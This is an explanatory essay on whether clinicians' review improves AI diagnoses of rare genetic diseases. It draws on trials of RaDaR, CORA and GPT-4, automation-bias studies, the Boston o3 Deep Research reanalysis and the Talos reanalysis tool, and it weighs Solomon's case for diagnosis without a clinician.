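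To test whether a clinician's review improves the AI's diagnoses, researchers must compare clinicians who have AI with the AI alone on the same cases. Studies often compare only clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't. That comparison shows whether the AI helps clinicians, but readers can easily mistake a good result for evidence that review works.

### The RaDaR trial

RaDaR is an open-source language model that reads ordinary clinical notes and lists likely rare diseases. It is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of RaDaR with 84 physicians from 28 hospitals. The physicians were paediatricians, neurologists and specialists in internal medicine, with a median of four years' experience.

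Each physician received five cases from their own field, taken from a pool of 50 real patients at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. The researchers cut off each record before the diagnosis or the result of a decisive test, such as a genetic test, appeared. The physicians first diagnosed the cases from their own knowledge, then tried them again with either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR. The researchers told the physicians who had only the internet not to use any language model.

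| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Average time per case | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Wrong but confident, as a share of all cases | 20% | 33% |

Using RaDaR instead of internet search raised physicians' accuracy by 21 percentage points and took no measurable extra time. The true gain is plausibly between 11 and 32 points. The graders accepted closely related diagnoses as correct, and the analysis left out the eight physicians who dropped out, but neither choice is likely to explain such a large difference.

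The table has no column for RaDaR alone because Chen and colleagues did not report its score on the trial's 50 cases. The nearest figure comes from 211 records at the same hospital, where RaDaR's five suggestions included the right disease 66.9% of the time. That is higher than the physicians' 49.4%, but it doesn't show that they rejected some of RaDaR's right answers, because the cases were different, the researchers cut the records at different points, and they marked the model more strictly than the physicians. The trial is good evidence that RaDaR helps doctors who are not geneticists, but it doesn't show whether those doctors would improve on RaDaR alone.

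The last row of the table is less encouraging. Physicians rated their confidence after each case, and those with RaDaR were confident in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the other group. The RaDaR group made fewer mistakes overall but more confident ones, with 60 in 180 cases compared with 39 in 200 without it. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may not order another test or ask a colleague, as an unsure doctor usually would. Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it needs repeating.

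### Having the right answer and choosing it

A Spanish study of paediatric cases appears to favour review. Contemporary Pediatrics' *AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that researchers at Hospital Sant Joan de Déu gave 50 real cases, half of them rare diseases, to 78 paediatric clinicians and four language models. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, named the right disease first in 60% of cases, against 48.2% for the clinicians. Its advantage was greatest for rare diseases, though its first answer was right in only half of those cases. When the researchers supplied extra clinical information, o1-preview and the clinicians together reached 94.3%, about 10% above the clinicians alone.

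That 94.3% is a "union" accuracy, which normally means that a case counts as solved if either the clinician or the model got the diagnosis right. It is therefore the score of an ideal reviewer who picks the right diagnosis whenever either is correct, but real reviewers sometimes pick the wrong one.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how well physicians choose between their own answer and an AI's. They gave 46 physicians who treat skin disease 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physician answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical texts, and could keep or change their answer. The physicians were right in 521 of 736 decisions (70.8%) alone and in 608 (82.6%) after seeing CORA's answer.

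By their published counts, CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). Either CORA or the physician was right in 692 (94.0%), almost identical to the Spanish figure. The physicians had both answers in front of them, but their final decisions were right in only 608, which is 84 fewer than that total and 36 fewer than CORA alone. Treated as a review of CORA's work, their decisions corrected 31 of its 92 errors and replaced 67 of its 644 right answers with wrong ones.

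The physicians did better with CORA than without it, but worse than CORA alone. The test used exam questions rather than patients, and Chanda and colleagues included only questions for which CORA had found enough source material, which probably raised its score. But the physicians were working in their own field, and they formed an opinion before they saw CORA's answer, which is often recommended as a safeguard against deferring to it.

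### When people improve on AI

A trial of an older model, GPT-4, drew attention to this problem. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders marked their reasoning and proposed next steps along with the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Solomon cites this trial when he argues that AI will come to work largely on its own.

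The comparison favoured the model in some respects. Its score came from three attempts at the same six cases, using instructions that the researchers had refined beforehand, whereas the physicians had to work out what to ask. The researchers also avoided exceedingly rare diseases. They suggested that physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, points out that nobody tested these explanations. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without physicians, because clinicians had selected and summarised the information that GPT-4 received.

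Unlike in Goh's trial, AI has usually helped physicians in later trials, as it did in the RaDaR trial. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial of 92 physicians in which access to GPT-4 raised scores on patient management decisions by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own. Neither trial, however, showed that physicians with AI reliably outperform the AI alone.

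Outside medicine, the pattern has exceptions, which depend on whether people or the AI perform better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. Adding people lowered performance by about half a standard deviation when the AI was better, but the combination outperformed both by a similar amount when the people were better.

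In one of the experiments, combining people's judgment with the AI's gave less accurate results than the AI alone on one task and more accurate results on another, although the design and the AI's accuracy were the same. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who struggle to spot fake reviews would probably also struggle to notice when the AI has misjudged one.

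Combinations showed losses when people chose among fixed options, as Chanda's physicians did. They appeared to show gains when people created something, such as a text or an image, though those gains could have been chance. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. Those combinations showed a slight gain on average, but three experiments are too few to rely on.

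This collection covers a broad range of tasks, many done by students or paid online workers, and it predates current language models. I would not use its averages to predict how a geneticist will do, but the rule about relative skill is plausible and fits the medical studies. The rule also means that a reviewer who improves one tool's results may worsen the results of the tool that replaces it.

### Automation bias and its opposite

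Reviewers go wrong in two ways. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong outputs, and they can also overrule right ones.

An experiment on liver cancer shows how averages can hide automation bias. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) describes a program built to distinguish the two most common cancers that start in the liver. The distinction matters because surgeons often treat one with a transplant but usually can't for the other. Eleven pathologists each read the same 80 slides twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the program's help and once without.

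On average, the pathologists were right 89.8% of the time alone and 91.4% with the program's help, a difference that could be due to chance. But Kiani and colleagues found large effects when they separated the slides by whether the program was right. A correct prediction multiplied the pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3, and a wrong one cut those odds to about a quarter. A pathologist who would otherwise be right nine times in ten would be right only about seven times in ten after a wrong prediction. Specialists in the digestive system were as susceptible as trainees.

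Review still improved the result in this experiment. The program alone was right on only 84.2% of slides, and the pathologists who used it did better. They were more accurate than the program even without its help, which is the condition under which Vaccaro and colleagues found gains.

References can make automation bias worse. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each passage that CORA cited supported its answer. In 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported CORA. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Still, the result matters for tools that give references, as DeepRare does, because a relevant-looking article may persuade a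 geneticist that she has already checked the diagnosis.

Overruling a correct output gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like independent judgement, but it was the more common failure in Chanda's experiment. In 171 decisions, the physician started with a wrong answer and CORA had the right one, and in 61 of these the physician did not adopt CORA's answer. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) similarly found that physicians who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. Not all of the uncorrected errors were missed chances, because the AI will have been wrong in some of those cases.

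Training reviewers to be more sceptical would reduce automation bias and probably increase wrongful overruling. Training them to trust the tool would do the reverse. To reduce both errors, reviewers need to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

### What a review is worth

The balance comes down to three numbers. Let *p* be the share of the AI's outputs that are right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *o* the share of its right outputs that the reviewer overturns. Review corrects (1 − *p*) × *c* of all outputs and spoils *p* × *o* of them, so it improves accuracy only if

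(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *o*.

Review made CORA's results worse. Reviewers caught 34% of its errors and overturned 10% of its right answers, but CORA was right about seven times as often as it was wrong, so they overturned more right answers than they caught errors. At that overturn rate, they would have had to catch 73% of the errors to break even.

In the invented clinic with 1,000 referrals, the effect of review depends on the tool. Suppose a hurried reviewer catches a third of wrong diagnoses and overturns 10% of right ones, roughly as Chanda's physicians did, while a careful reviewer catches two thirds and overturns 2%.

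| Tool's setting | Right and wrong diagnoses issued | Hurried reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 210 right, 790 wrong | Stops 263 wrong, loses 21 right | Stops 527 wrong, loses 4 right |
| Moderate threshold | 180 right, 70 wrong | Stops 23 wrong, loses 18 right | Stops 47 wrong, loses 4 right |
| Strict threshold | 120 right, 8 wrong | Stops 3 wrong, loses 12 right | Stops 5 wrong, loses 2 right |

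If the tool always gives an answer, even a hurried review is essential. If it answers only when it meets the strict threshold, a hurried reviewer loses about four and a half correct diagnoses for every wrong one they stop. A careful reviewer still improves the result, but only for a few patients per thousand referrals.

Counting diagnoses gives the two errors equal weight, but one may be worse than the other. A false genetic diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment, mislead relatives and end the search for the real cause. If the reviewer rejects a correct diagnosis, the patient is left without an answer, but someone may still find it. If accepting a false diagnosis is more than about four and a half times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the hurried reviewer is worth having even at the strict threshold.

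The table probably overstates the share of errors that reviewers catch at strict thresholds, because it uses the same rate for every setting. The errors that remain at a strict threshold are those in which the tool was most confident, and they may well be the hardest for a person to spot.

### Reviewing a genetic diagnosis

The physicians in these experiments could only choose between opinions or, at best, search for more to read. A geneticist can order tests to get new evidence, such as the parents' results that led to Nora's variant being classified as likely pathogenic. These tests can reveal the reviewer's mistakes as well as the AI's. If the geneticist had wrongly doubted the variant, the parents' results would have given her a reason to reconsider. Being able to order more tests should therefore help reviewers catch more of the AI's errors and permanently overturn fewer of its correct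 answers.

One of Chen's patients had had fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and exome sequencing of a blood sample had found nothing. When the researchers later ran RaDaR on the old records, it suggested PIK3CA-related overgrowth from the notes of the first visit. Physicians at the hospital did not consider that diagnosis until the fourth visit. Genetic testing of a tissue sample then supported it. The blood test had missed the variant because only some of the patient's cells carried it. RaDaR could have prompted the biopsy months earlier, but physicians would still have needed the biopsy to support the diagnosis.

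A test helps only if somebody has enough doubt to order it, which is why the confident errors in the RaDaR trial are worrying. The test must also be able to reveal the error. Suppose a program attributed Nora's delay to the single cystic fibrosis variant she carries. Repeating the sequencing by another method would confirm that she has the variant, which would make the false diagnosis look better supported. Catching the error requires knowing that one copy cannot cause the disease, and a program can check that as well as a person can.

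Some of the protection comes from parental testing rather than the reviewer. A laboratory could require that testing before it releases any diagnosis based on a possible new variant, and software could enforce the rule. The stronger argument for a reviewer is that she may have information the tool lacks. A geneticist who reads only a written summary may have little to add, since specialists did worse than DeepRare on that task, but one who has examined Nora may have evidence the software never received. A laboratory specialist who signs a report without contact with the family resembles the physicians in these trials much more than Nora's geneticist does.

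Geneticists may also learn from their results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's findings. Combinations of humans and AI tended to do better in experiments where participants learned whether they had been right, and explanations from the AI were associated with gains only when participants also received that feedback. The evidence is tentative, since few experiments offered feedback and none of these comparisons was randomised. Confirmatory tests give geneticists this feedback, but slowly, and a geneticist may see a particular disease only once in a career.

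Reviewers could also perform worse in routine work than they did in the trials. CORA was wrong in one decision out of eight, and its reviewers had only 16 decisions to make. At the strict threshold, the hypothetical clinic's tool is wrong in one diagnosis out of 16, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct reports may stop looking closely.

None of these experiments compared reviewed and unreviewed AI diagnoses in real genetics patients. A laboratory could test its reviewers without putting anyone at risk by mixing reports on solved cases into their normal queue and planting a wrong diagnosis in some of them. With about 100 planted errors, it could estimate the share they catch to within ten percentage points. Estimating how often they overturn correct diagnoses would take several hundred correct reports, because they may do so in only a few per cent of cases.

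## What happens when AI rereads unsolved cases and experts check it?

The best evidence on AI and expert review in real patients comes from reanalyzing the stored genetic data of people whose first test found no cause.

### Why an old genome can yield a new answer

If Nora's variant had been in a gene that nobody had yet linked to disease, her first report would have contained no diagnosis, but researchers might have made the link later. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* (Best, Fehlberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that OMIM, a standard catalogue of genetic diseases, gains about 200 entries a year. Laboratories also reclassify old variants, newer software finds missing or duplicated stretches of DNA that older software did not detect, and children develop new symptoms as they grow. The paper cites a pooled analysis of 29 studies in which reanalysis after about two years produced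 a diagnosis for 10% of people who had none.

Some patients get their first report months before researchers publish the evidence needed to diagnose them. *Approach to Cohort-Wide Re-Analysis of Exome Data in 1000 Individuals* describes a strict search of stored exomes from 1,040 people, which produced nine relevant findings. Five of them depended on evidence about the gene that researchers published a median of nine months after the patient's first report, so the first analysts could not have reported them.

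New knowledge can also undermine an old diagnosis. Larger population databases have shown that some variants suspected of causing rare diseases are too common to do so, and expert groups have rejected some supposed links between genes and diseases. A programme that rechecks only undiagnosed patients will miss patients whose diagnoses have become doubtful.

### Why specialists can't keep up

Best and colleagues audited all seven Australian laboratories accredited for this kind of testing. Between 2018 and 2021, the laboratories carried out more than 25,000 new tests and 950 reanalyses. The audit produced a widely quoted estimate that 17,000 Australians would benefit from reanalysis. To reach it, Best and colleagues assumed that 30% of first tests gave a diagnosis and counted everyone else as worth reanalysing. At the pooled yield of 10%, only about 1,700 of those people would get a diagnosis.

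Reanalysis usually happened only if a clinician asked for it, and a third of the clinicians in an accompanying survey had not asked in the past year. Laboratories charged 200 to 425 Australian dollars, but staff ranked lack of workforce capacity above cost as a barrier. According to *An evaluation of pipelines for DNA variant detection*, one clinical exome can take several hours of expert work, so laboratories give new patients priority. If each of the 17,000 took three hours, the work would occupy about 30 full-time specialists for a year. By then, there would be new discoveries to check against the first files.

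Computing time is a much smaller obstacle. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* reports that Solve-RD, a European project, ran its filters over 4,411 cases in under 37 hours. The team made the filters strict to limit how much its experts would have to interpret.

### What the Boston team gave the model

In June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI published a study in the journal *NEJM AI* that tested a language model on unsolved cases of rare disease. They used o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches published material and writes a report with references. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes how they applied it to 376 cases that earlier analysis had failed to solve. Many of these cases had already been through several analysis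 systems and meetings of specialists.

The model started from a filtered list of each patient's genetic variants rather than raw DNA. Alan Beggs, director of the hospital's Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research, which ran the study, explained in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) that a patient's file can contain 500,000 variants. An analyst first removes the common ones, leaving up to 10,000. For each variant, the model received its rarity, its predicted effect, its ClinVar classification and the quality of the sequencing signal in each family member tested. It also received the patient's HPO terms, age and gender, and sometimes a clinician's notes. Most cases included data from both parents.

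The team asked the model for the most plausible genetic explanation and the evidence behind it. The model took six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026).

The researchers had first refined their instructions to the model on solved cases. When it repeatedly made the same mistake, such as trusting a variant supported by too few sequencing reads, they added a warning. The model eventually found the right gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 patients with various rare diseases, and the right diagnosis for 45 of 57 with neuromuscular disease. These scores probably overstate its accuracy a little, because the team used the same cases to improve the instructions.

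### How 18 leads became diagnoses

At least two team members used the ACMG/AMP scheme to examine each candidate from the unsolved cases and settled disagreements by consensus. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only if the experts classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a laboratory certified under US federal rules confirmed it, and the clinical team gave the family the result.

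Eighteen patients (4.8%) received a diagnosis this way: 10 of 100 with neurodevelopmental conditions, 4 of 61 with neuromuscular disease, 2 of 15 with early psychosis, and 2 of 200 children who had died suddenly and without explanation. Without the last group, the yield would have been about 9%, so the overall figure depends heavily on which patients the team included.

Someone outside the team had already diagnosed seven of the 18 patients, but those diagnoses were missing from the records the team reviewed. The other 11 patients (2.9%) received new diagnoses. The seven rediscoveries are still useful evidence because they amount to an accidental blind test, in which neither the model nor its reviewers had been given the earlier diagnosis.

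Kyra, one of the neuromuscular patients, first showed weakness at age nine and learned its cause, a variant in the gene HSPB8, about a week before her 28th birthday. In a child with early psychosis, the causal change was not in the table. The model connected a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 with the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing. Genome sequencing confirmed the deletion. A filter that discarded poor-quality readings would have removed the evidence the model used.

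### The leads that failed

OpenAI's account gives no count of rejected leads, and the company acknowledges that the researchers did not measure the workload from false positives. The closest thing to a figure comes from Beggs, who said the model usually nominates two to six variants per case, and "maybe none is the right answer". Across 376 cases, that would mean roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates, or 40 to 125 per diagnosis.

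Releasing all of the model's suggestions unreviewed would have given most families several possible causes and no way to choose between them. If the team had instead sent each family only the model's preferred answer, at most 18 of the 376 families (about 5%) would have received a diagnosis that experts later confirmed. The rest would have received an unconfirmed explanation or, where the model could not name a cause, nothing. Some of those explanations may yet prove right. The same workflow had been right for 94% of the 51 solved cases, but all of those had a known cause to find.

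A laboratory could try to release only the model's most confident answers. In the solved cases, its confidence score averaged 85.6 out of 100 when it was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer. These scores helped reviewers decide where to look first, but nobody had calibrated them, and OpenAI does not say how many unsolved cases received a high score but no diagnosis. That number would show whether the model could reliably abstain in the patients for whom abstaining matters.

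No one has published a breakdown of why leads failed. OpenAI says language models can misread context or produce plausible explanations that fail on closer inspection. Other leads must have failed because the evidence was too weak to classify the variant as likely pathogenic.

A rejected lead may still be correct. In one patient with vitiligo, a disease in which the skin loses its pigment, the model singled out a small deletion in the gene S1PR1. Catherine Brownstein, who leads gene discovery at the Manton Center, was incredulous until she read the papers the model had found, one of them about 25 years old. Her team is now investigating the idea. It is a good research hypothesis, but an unreviewed report would have presented it to the patient as the cause.

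The reviewers may also have rejected some correct leads. They could see the model's confidence scores, which may have swayed their judgement either way. Laboratory confirmation does little to rule out a variant that is real but does not explain the illness, as with Nora's single cystic fibrosis variant.

A separate programme at the same hospital did report what happened to its leads. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* describes a partly automated search whose candidates went back to the clinicians treating 42 patients. On review, 33 were highly suspicious, three were possible variants of uncertain significance, and the other six, or one in seven, fit neither category. This search was narrower than the language model's, so the two rates are not comparable, but the pilot shows that a team can record review outcomes without much difficulty.

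### OpenAI's part in the study

OpenAI made the model, supported the research and employs one of the study's co-authors. Its charitable arm, the OpenAI Foundation, is paying for the next stage, in which the Manton Center will build other clinics a tool that does not depend on one company's model.

These interests are unlikely to have inflated the 18 diagnoses, since a certified laboratory had to confirm each one. They matter more for what the study left out. The team did not measure cost, clinicians' effort or time saved, all of which a buyer would need to know. Such measurement is feasible. *Evidence Aggregator*, which describes a Microsoft tool that finds and summarises papers for analysts, reports that the tool cut review time by 34% in tests. OpenAI lists the gaps and says that its study is not evidence for using its models to diagnose disease. Spichak (2026), in *How AI Is Speeding Up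 the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, reports that the hospital plans to measure false positives and clinician effort next.

The study also had no comparison group. In several of the solved cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so a much simpler program might have found it.

### Talos and its short list

Talos is one of those simpler programs. Australian researchers developed it with Microsoft and the Broad Institute, an American research centre. It applies fixed rules to a patient's stored variants, and Microsoft's *Talos* (2026) explains the steps.

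1. Talos starts with the variants that the laboratory has already called and adds information that will not change, such as the predicted effect on the protein.
2. It looks up each gene in PanelApp Australia, a public database of genes and the diseases they cause, and each variant in ClinVar. Both change constantly as experts add evidence.
3. It keeps the variants most likely to meet the ACMG/AMP criteria for a clinical report, then checks them against the inheritance pattern, the relatives' DNA and, if available, the patient's symptoms. This check should remove a variant like Nora's single cystic fibrosis copy.
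4. On later runs, it reports only variants for which the evidence has changed.

The developers tested Talos on 1,089 patients after experts had analysed their data by hand. Among critically ill Australian children tested with both parents, it recovered 90% of the diagnoses within its scope and flagged a median of 1.3 candidates per family. In American families whose earlier tests had found nothing, it recovered 47 of 54 diagnoses with an equally short list. *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients* describes longer lists from earlier methods. A laboratory's manual method left a median of 121 variants to review, and partial automation cut this to 11.

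Exomiser found about as many of the diagnoses as Talos when reviewers read its entire ranked list, but Talos did significantly better when they read only the first five variants. Because the two programs found different variants, Microsoft recommends using both.

Talos misses some diagnoses because it keeps its list short. Many of those it missed involved recessive variants with no supporting entry in ClinVar. Human analysts had classified these by other means, such as laboratory experiments or proof that a child's two variants lay on opposite copies of the gene. Talos also does not search for new disease genes, so it could not have suggested S1PR1.

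Microsoft hopes that newer AI models will help Talos catch more, but they could also lengthen the list. *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics* (Ilić, Krasić and colleagues, 2026) cites a rare-disease cohort in which experts agreed with only 32.9% of AlphaMissense's pathogenic classifications.

The developers then ran Talos on data from 4,735 people who were still undiagnosed after testing. It led to 241 new diagnoses, a yield of 5.1%. New links between genes and diseases accounted for 32% of these diagnoses, and new evidence about particular variants for 22%. Better filtering and analysis accounted for 45%, including cases in which the original filter had matched the patient's symptoms too narrowly, as the gene panels had in Northern Ireland.

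Accredited laboratories confirmed every variant behind these diagnoses as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, but Talos also listed variants that did not lead to a diagnosis. If the list averaged 1.3 candidates per person here too, reviewers saw about 6,000 candidates, or 25 for each diagnosis. The number may be higher, because most of these patients had no parental DNA available to narrow the search. Without a reviewer, Talos would therefore also have sent out far more false leads than diagnoses.

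The similar yields of 4.8% and 5.1% don't show that the two systems are equally good. The Boston patients had generally been through more expert review, and over half of them belonged to the group with a 1% yield. Nobody has reported running both systems on the same patients.

### Who still does the work

| Task | o3 Deep Research in Boston | Talos |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to search again | Researchers | Software, for everyone enrolled |
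| Reducing the variant file | Analysts, before the model starts | Software |
| Gathering published evidence | The model | Experts who maintain the public databases |
| Candidates left to review | About two to six per patient | About 1.3 per patient at first, then one per 200 patients a month |
| Classifying the variant | At least two experts | Laboratory specialists |
| Confirming it and telling the family | Laboratory and clinicians | Laboratory and clinicians |

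The language model removes most of the reading. Brownstein said that she can spend several hours on one variant before ruling it out, and that she tires after a few pages of search results, whereas the model continued to page 30. Her team still has to check the candidates it finds, and one run over the Manton Center's roughly 2,000 families without a diagnosis could produce 4,000 to 12,000 of them.

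Talos spares analysts most of the searching, and it relies on thousands of judgements that experts elsewhere have already recorded. Its advantage grows with repeated runs. Over 29 monthly cycles, 92% of the diagnoses came from a group's first pass, and later passes gave analysts about one new variant per 200 patients. On average, patients were diagnosed 32 days after the decisive evidence became public. Preparing 1,000 genomes cost about 11 dollars, and each monthly run cost a few cents per group.

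For the 17,000 Australians, a first pass would produce about 22,000 candidates. Reviewing them would take 11,000 hours, assuming half an hour each, while a manual search would take 51,000 hours at three hours per person. Each later month would add about 85 candidates and 43 hours of review. A stricter filter could reduce the work but would miss some diagnoses. The search of 1,040 exomes needed only 20 hours of assessment, or just over two hours per finding, but its yield was under 1%.

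One Australian laboratory, VCGS, already works this way. It now reanalyses all eligible undiagnosed patients from 2019 onwards every month, unless they opt out, according to its *Automated reanalysis using Talos*.

### Is this the best place to remove the reviewer?

The case for automating reanalysis is stronger than for automating a first test, because reanalysis often wouldn't happen otherwise. About 16,000 of the 17,000 Australians had received none. A program that found only half of the available diagnoses would leave these patients better off, but it would be a poor substitute for a specialist reading a new patient's genome.

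This argument is a reason to tolerate missed diagnoses but not false ones. A patient whose file nobody reopens remains undiagnosed, but she doesn't receive a wrong diagnosis. False leads are also especially common in reanalysis, because earlier analysts have already diagnosed the patients whose causes were easy to find. Few of the remaining patients have a findable cause, as in the invented paediatric service.

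Removing the reviewer would also save very little time once the first pass is over. The estimate above is 43 hours a month for 17,000 patients, or about a third of one full-time job. Reaching families afterwards is slower. The Boston pilot ran into trouble because clinicians had left the hospital and patients were hard to reach, and someone would still have to find the family if the report were unreviewed. In *Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis* (King, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), even the Australian staff who supported automation wanted a person to check each result before its release.

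Talos does decide without a reviewer which patients' files specialists see. In a typical later month it reports nothing new for about 199 patients in 200, and no specialist looks at their files. That is reasonable when the alternative is no search, as long as nobody assumes the search is thorough. Talos missed about one in ten of the diagnoses that experts had made in the Australian test families, and VCGS searches only for the problem that prompted the original test. Families who know that the laboratory searches every month may wrongly take hearing nothing as a sign that there is nothing to find. If a child develops new symptoms, her doctor still needs to ask for a fresh analysis.

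## What is the case for diagnosis without a clinician?

Even in reanalysis, where expert time is scarcest, the staff who run the programmes want a person to check each result. Benjamin Solomon, a physician geneticist at the US National Human Genome Research Institute, doubts that such checks will last. In a comment published in April 2026, he predicts that AI will take over much of the work of his specialty.

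He argues that there are too few geneticists, and that none of them can know all the thousands of diseases they might meet. Much of their work relies on images, text and sequence data, which software handles well, and hardly any of it involves surgery or other procedures. Once AI outperforms clinicians at these tasks, he reasons, adding a clinician brings little benefit, and whoever pays for care can save a great deal by employing fewer clinicians.

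### Too few specialists and too many diseases

The shortage of medical geneticists is well documented, though most of the figures are several years old. In *The 2019 US medical genetics workforce*, 491 practising clinical geneticists reported that 39% of non-emergency patients waited more than three months to be seen. Many said their institution had a post vacant for over three years. *American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics ACT Sheets* gives an average across US states of two medical geneticists per 500,000 people and lists none in Wyoming.

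Ireland had about a quarter as many clinical geneticists for its population. *Genetic services survey* reports five working full-time for 5 million people, and waits of up to two years. In December 2022, 2,799 people were waiting, 1,002 of them for more than a year. If the five geneticists each saw 13 new patients a week, the American average, they would need 43 weeks to see everyone on the list, even if nobody else joined it. In *A comprehensive approach to users from a Brazilian clinical genetics service*, 20 of the 36 patients who reported a delay had waited more than a year.

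Training more geneticists would take a long time. In the United States, each one needs about 12 years of university and medical training, according to *Evaluating a general pediatric/adult genetic counseling clinic in a Midwest medical center*. Petty, Siewert and Sorci, who interviewed geneticists in Wisconsin, note that training posts go unfilled and many geneticists are nearing retirement.

However, where geneticists are scarce, genetic counsellors and laboratory specialists could check more of the results and refer difficult cases to geneticists. The Midwest paper notes that the number of genetic counsellors has grown over the past decade, while the number of medical geneticists has not kept pace. A health service could try sharing the work this way before it removed the reviewer.

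Solomon's point about the number of diseases is harder to answer by hiring more doctors, because no doctor can know them all. But a reviewer can check whether a disease fits without having thought of it first. Catherine Brownstein had not connected S1PR1 with vitiligo before seeing the model's output, but she could still read the papers and decide that the idea needed more work.

Checking a diagnosis is also harder for rare diseases. Aranzazu Viñas, a researcher at the University of the Basque Country, told Spichak that people learn poorly from weak evidence, so they may find AI errors especially hard to detect in these cases. The tools are less accurate on the rarest diseases too. People's limited knowledge of rare diseases is therefore a good reason to let software suggest diagnoses, but it doesn't justify trusting those suggestions for the diseases people know least about, where the software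 is also less accurate.

### Can software take over the whole job?

Solomon expects AI to take over geneticists' work gradually, through separate tools rather than one system. These tools would find patients, take family histories, analyse genomes and answer questions, and health services would combine them until little non-physical work remained for clinicians.

Errors also accumulate when tasks are done in sequence. If five steps each go right 95% of the time, and no later step catches an earlier mistake, the whole process goes right only 77% of the time. Solomon himself warns that AI can miscalculate a couple's chance of having another affected child. Such a mistake could affect whether Nora's parents have another baby, even if the diagnosis were correct.

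His claim that clinicians add little relies mainly on Goh's trial of GPT-4 and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Those results support him where the AI is clearly better than the clinician, but nobody has yet shown that advantage across the full range of patients in a genetics clinic.

The financial argument is the most convincing as a prediction. Solomon points out that several companies are racing to train AI to do physicians' work, and he thinks governments, insurers and hospital networks will find the savings hard to resist. He expects rules that require a human in the loop to delay the change only briefly. For now, though, an American hospital that removed the clinician might have no way to bill for the work. Epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that American reimbursement has no category for care delivered without a clinician.

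### What Solomon predicts and what he recommends

Solomon predicts that clinicians will be displaced, but this doesn't mean they should be, since market pressure could remove geneticists whether or not patients benefited. He used to reassure audiences that there would still be plenty of jobs for clinicians, and says he no longer believes it. He expects a smaller number of geneticists to act like air traffic controllers, managing many conversations between patients and AI without directly overseeing each one. AI would diagnose most of those patients autonomously.

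His recommendations are much more cautious. He wants clinicians to learn where AI works and where it fails, and to help redesign the health system so that patients benefit. He also calls for rigorous prospective trials in real clinics and warns against installing tools just because they have done well on paper. He notes that language models that recognise a genetic condition from an expert's description struggle when patients describe it in their own words. In Thailand, a tool that checked for diabetic eye disease ran into technical problems and frustrated staff, and the clinic needed a different approach. He thinks AI could reduce inequalities in care but sees a significant danger that it will widen them.

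If Solomon is right about the finances, health services may adopt autonomous diagnosis before anyone has run the trials he wants. Someone who accepts his whole forecast could therefore reasonably want stronger rules on human review until there are trial results.

### When the alternative is no specialist

The best argument for autonomous diagnosis is that many families can't get a careful consultation with a geneticist, or must wait years for one. Critics usually compare an AI diagnosis with such a consultation, in which the geneticist examines the child, orders the right tests and explains the result. For families without that access, the fair comparison is with what would happen otherwise. Even seeing a specialist doesn't guarantee a diagnosis. A workshop speaker said that fewer than 40% of patients with a suspected rare disease receive one, according to the National Academies' *Exploring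 Applications of AI in Genomics and Precision Health* (2026).

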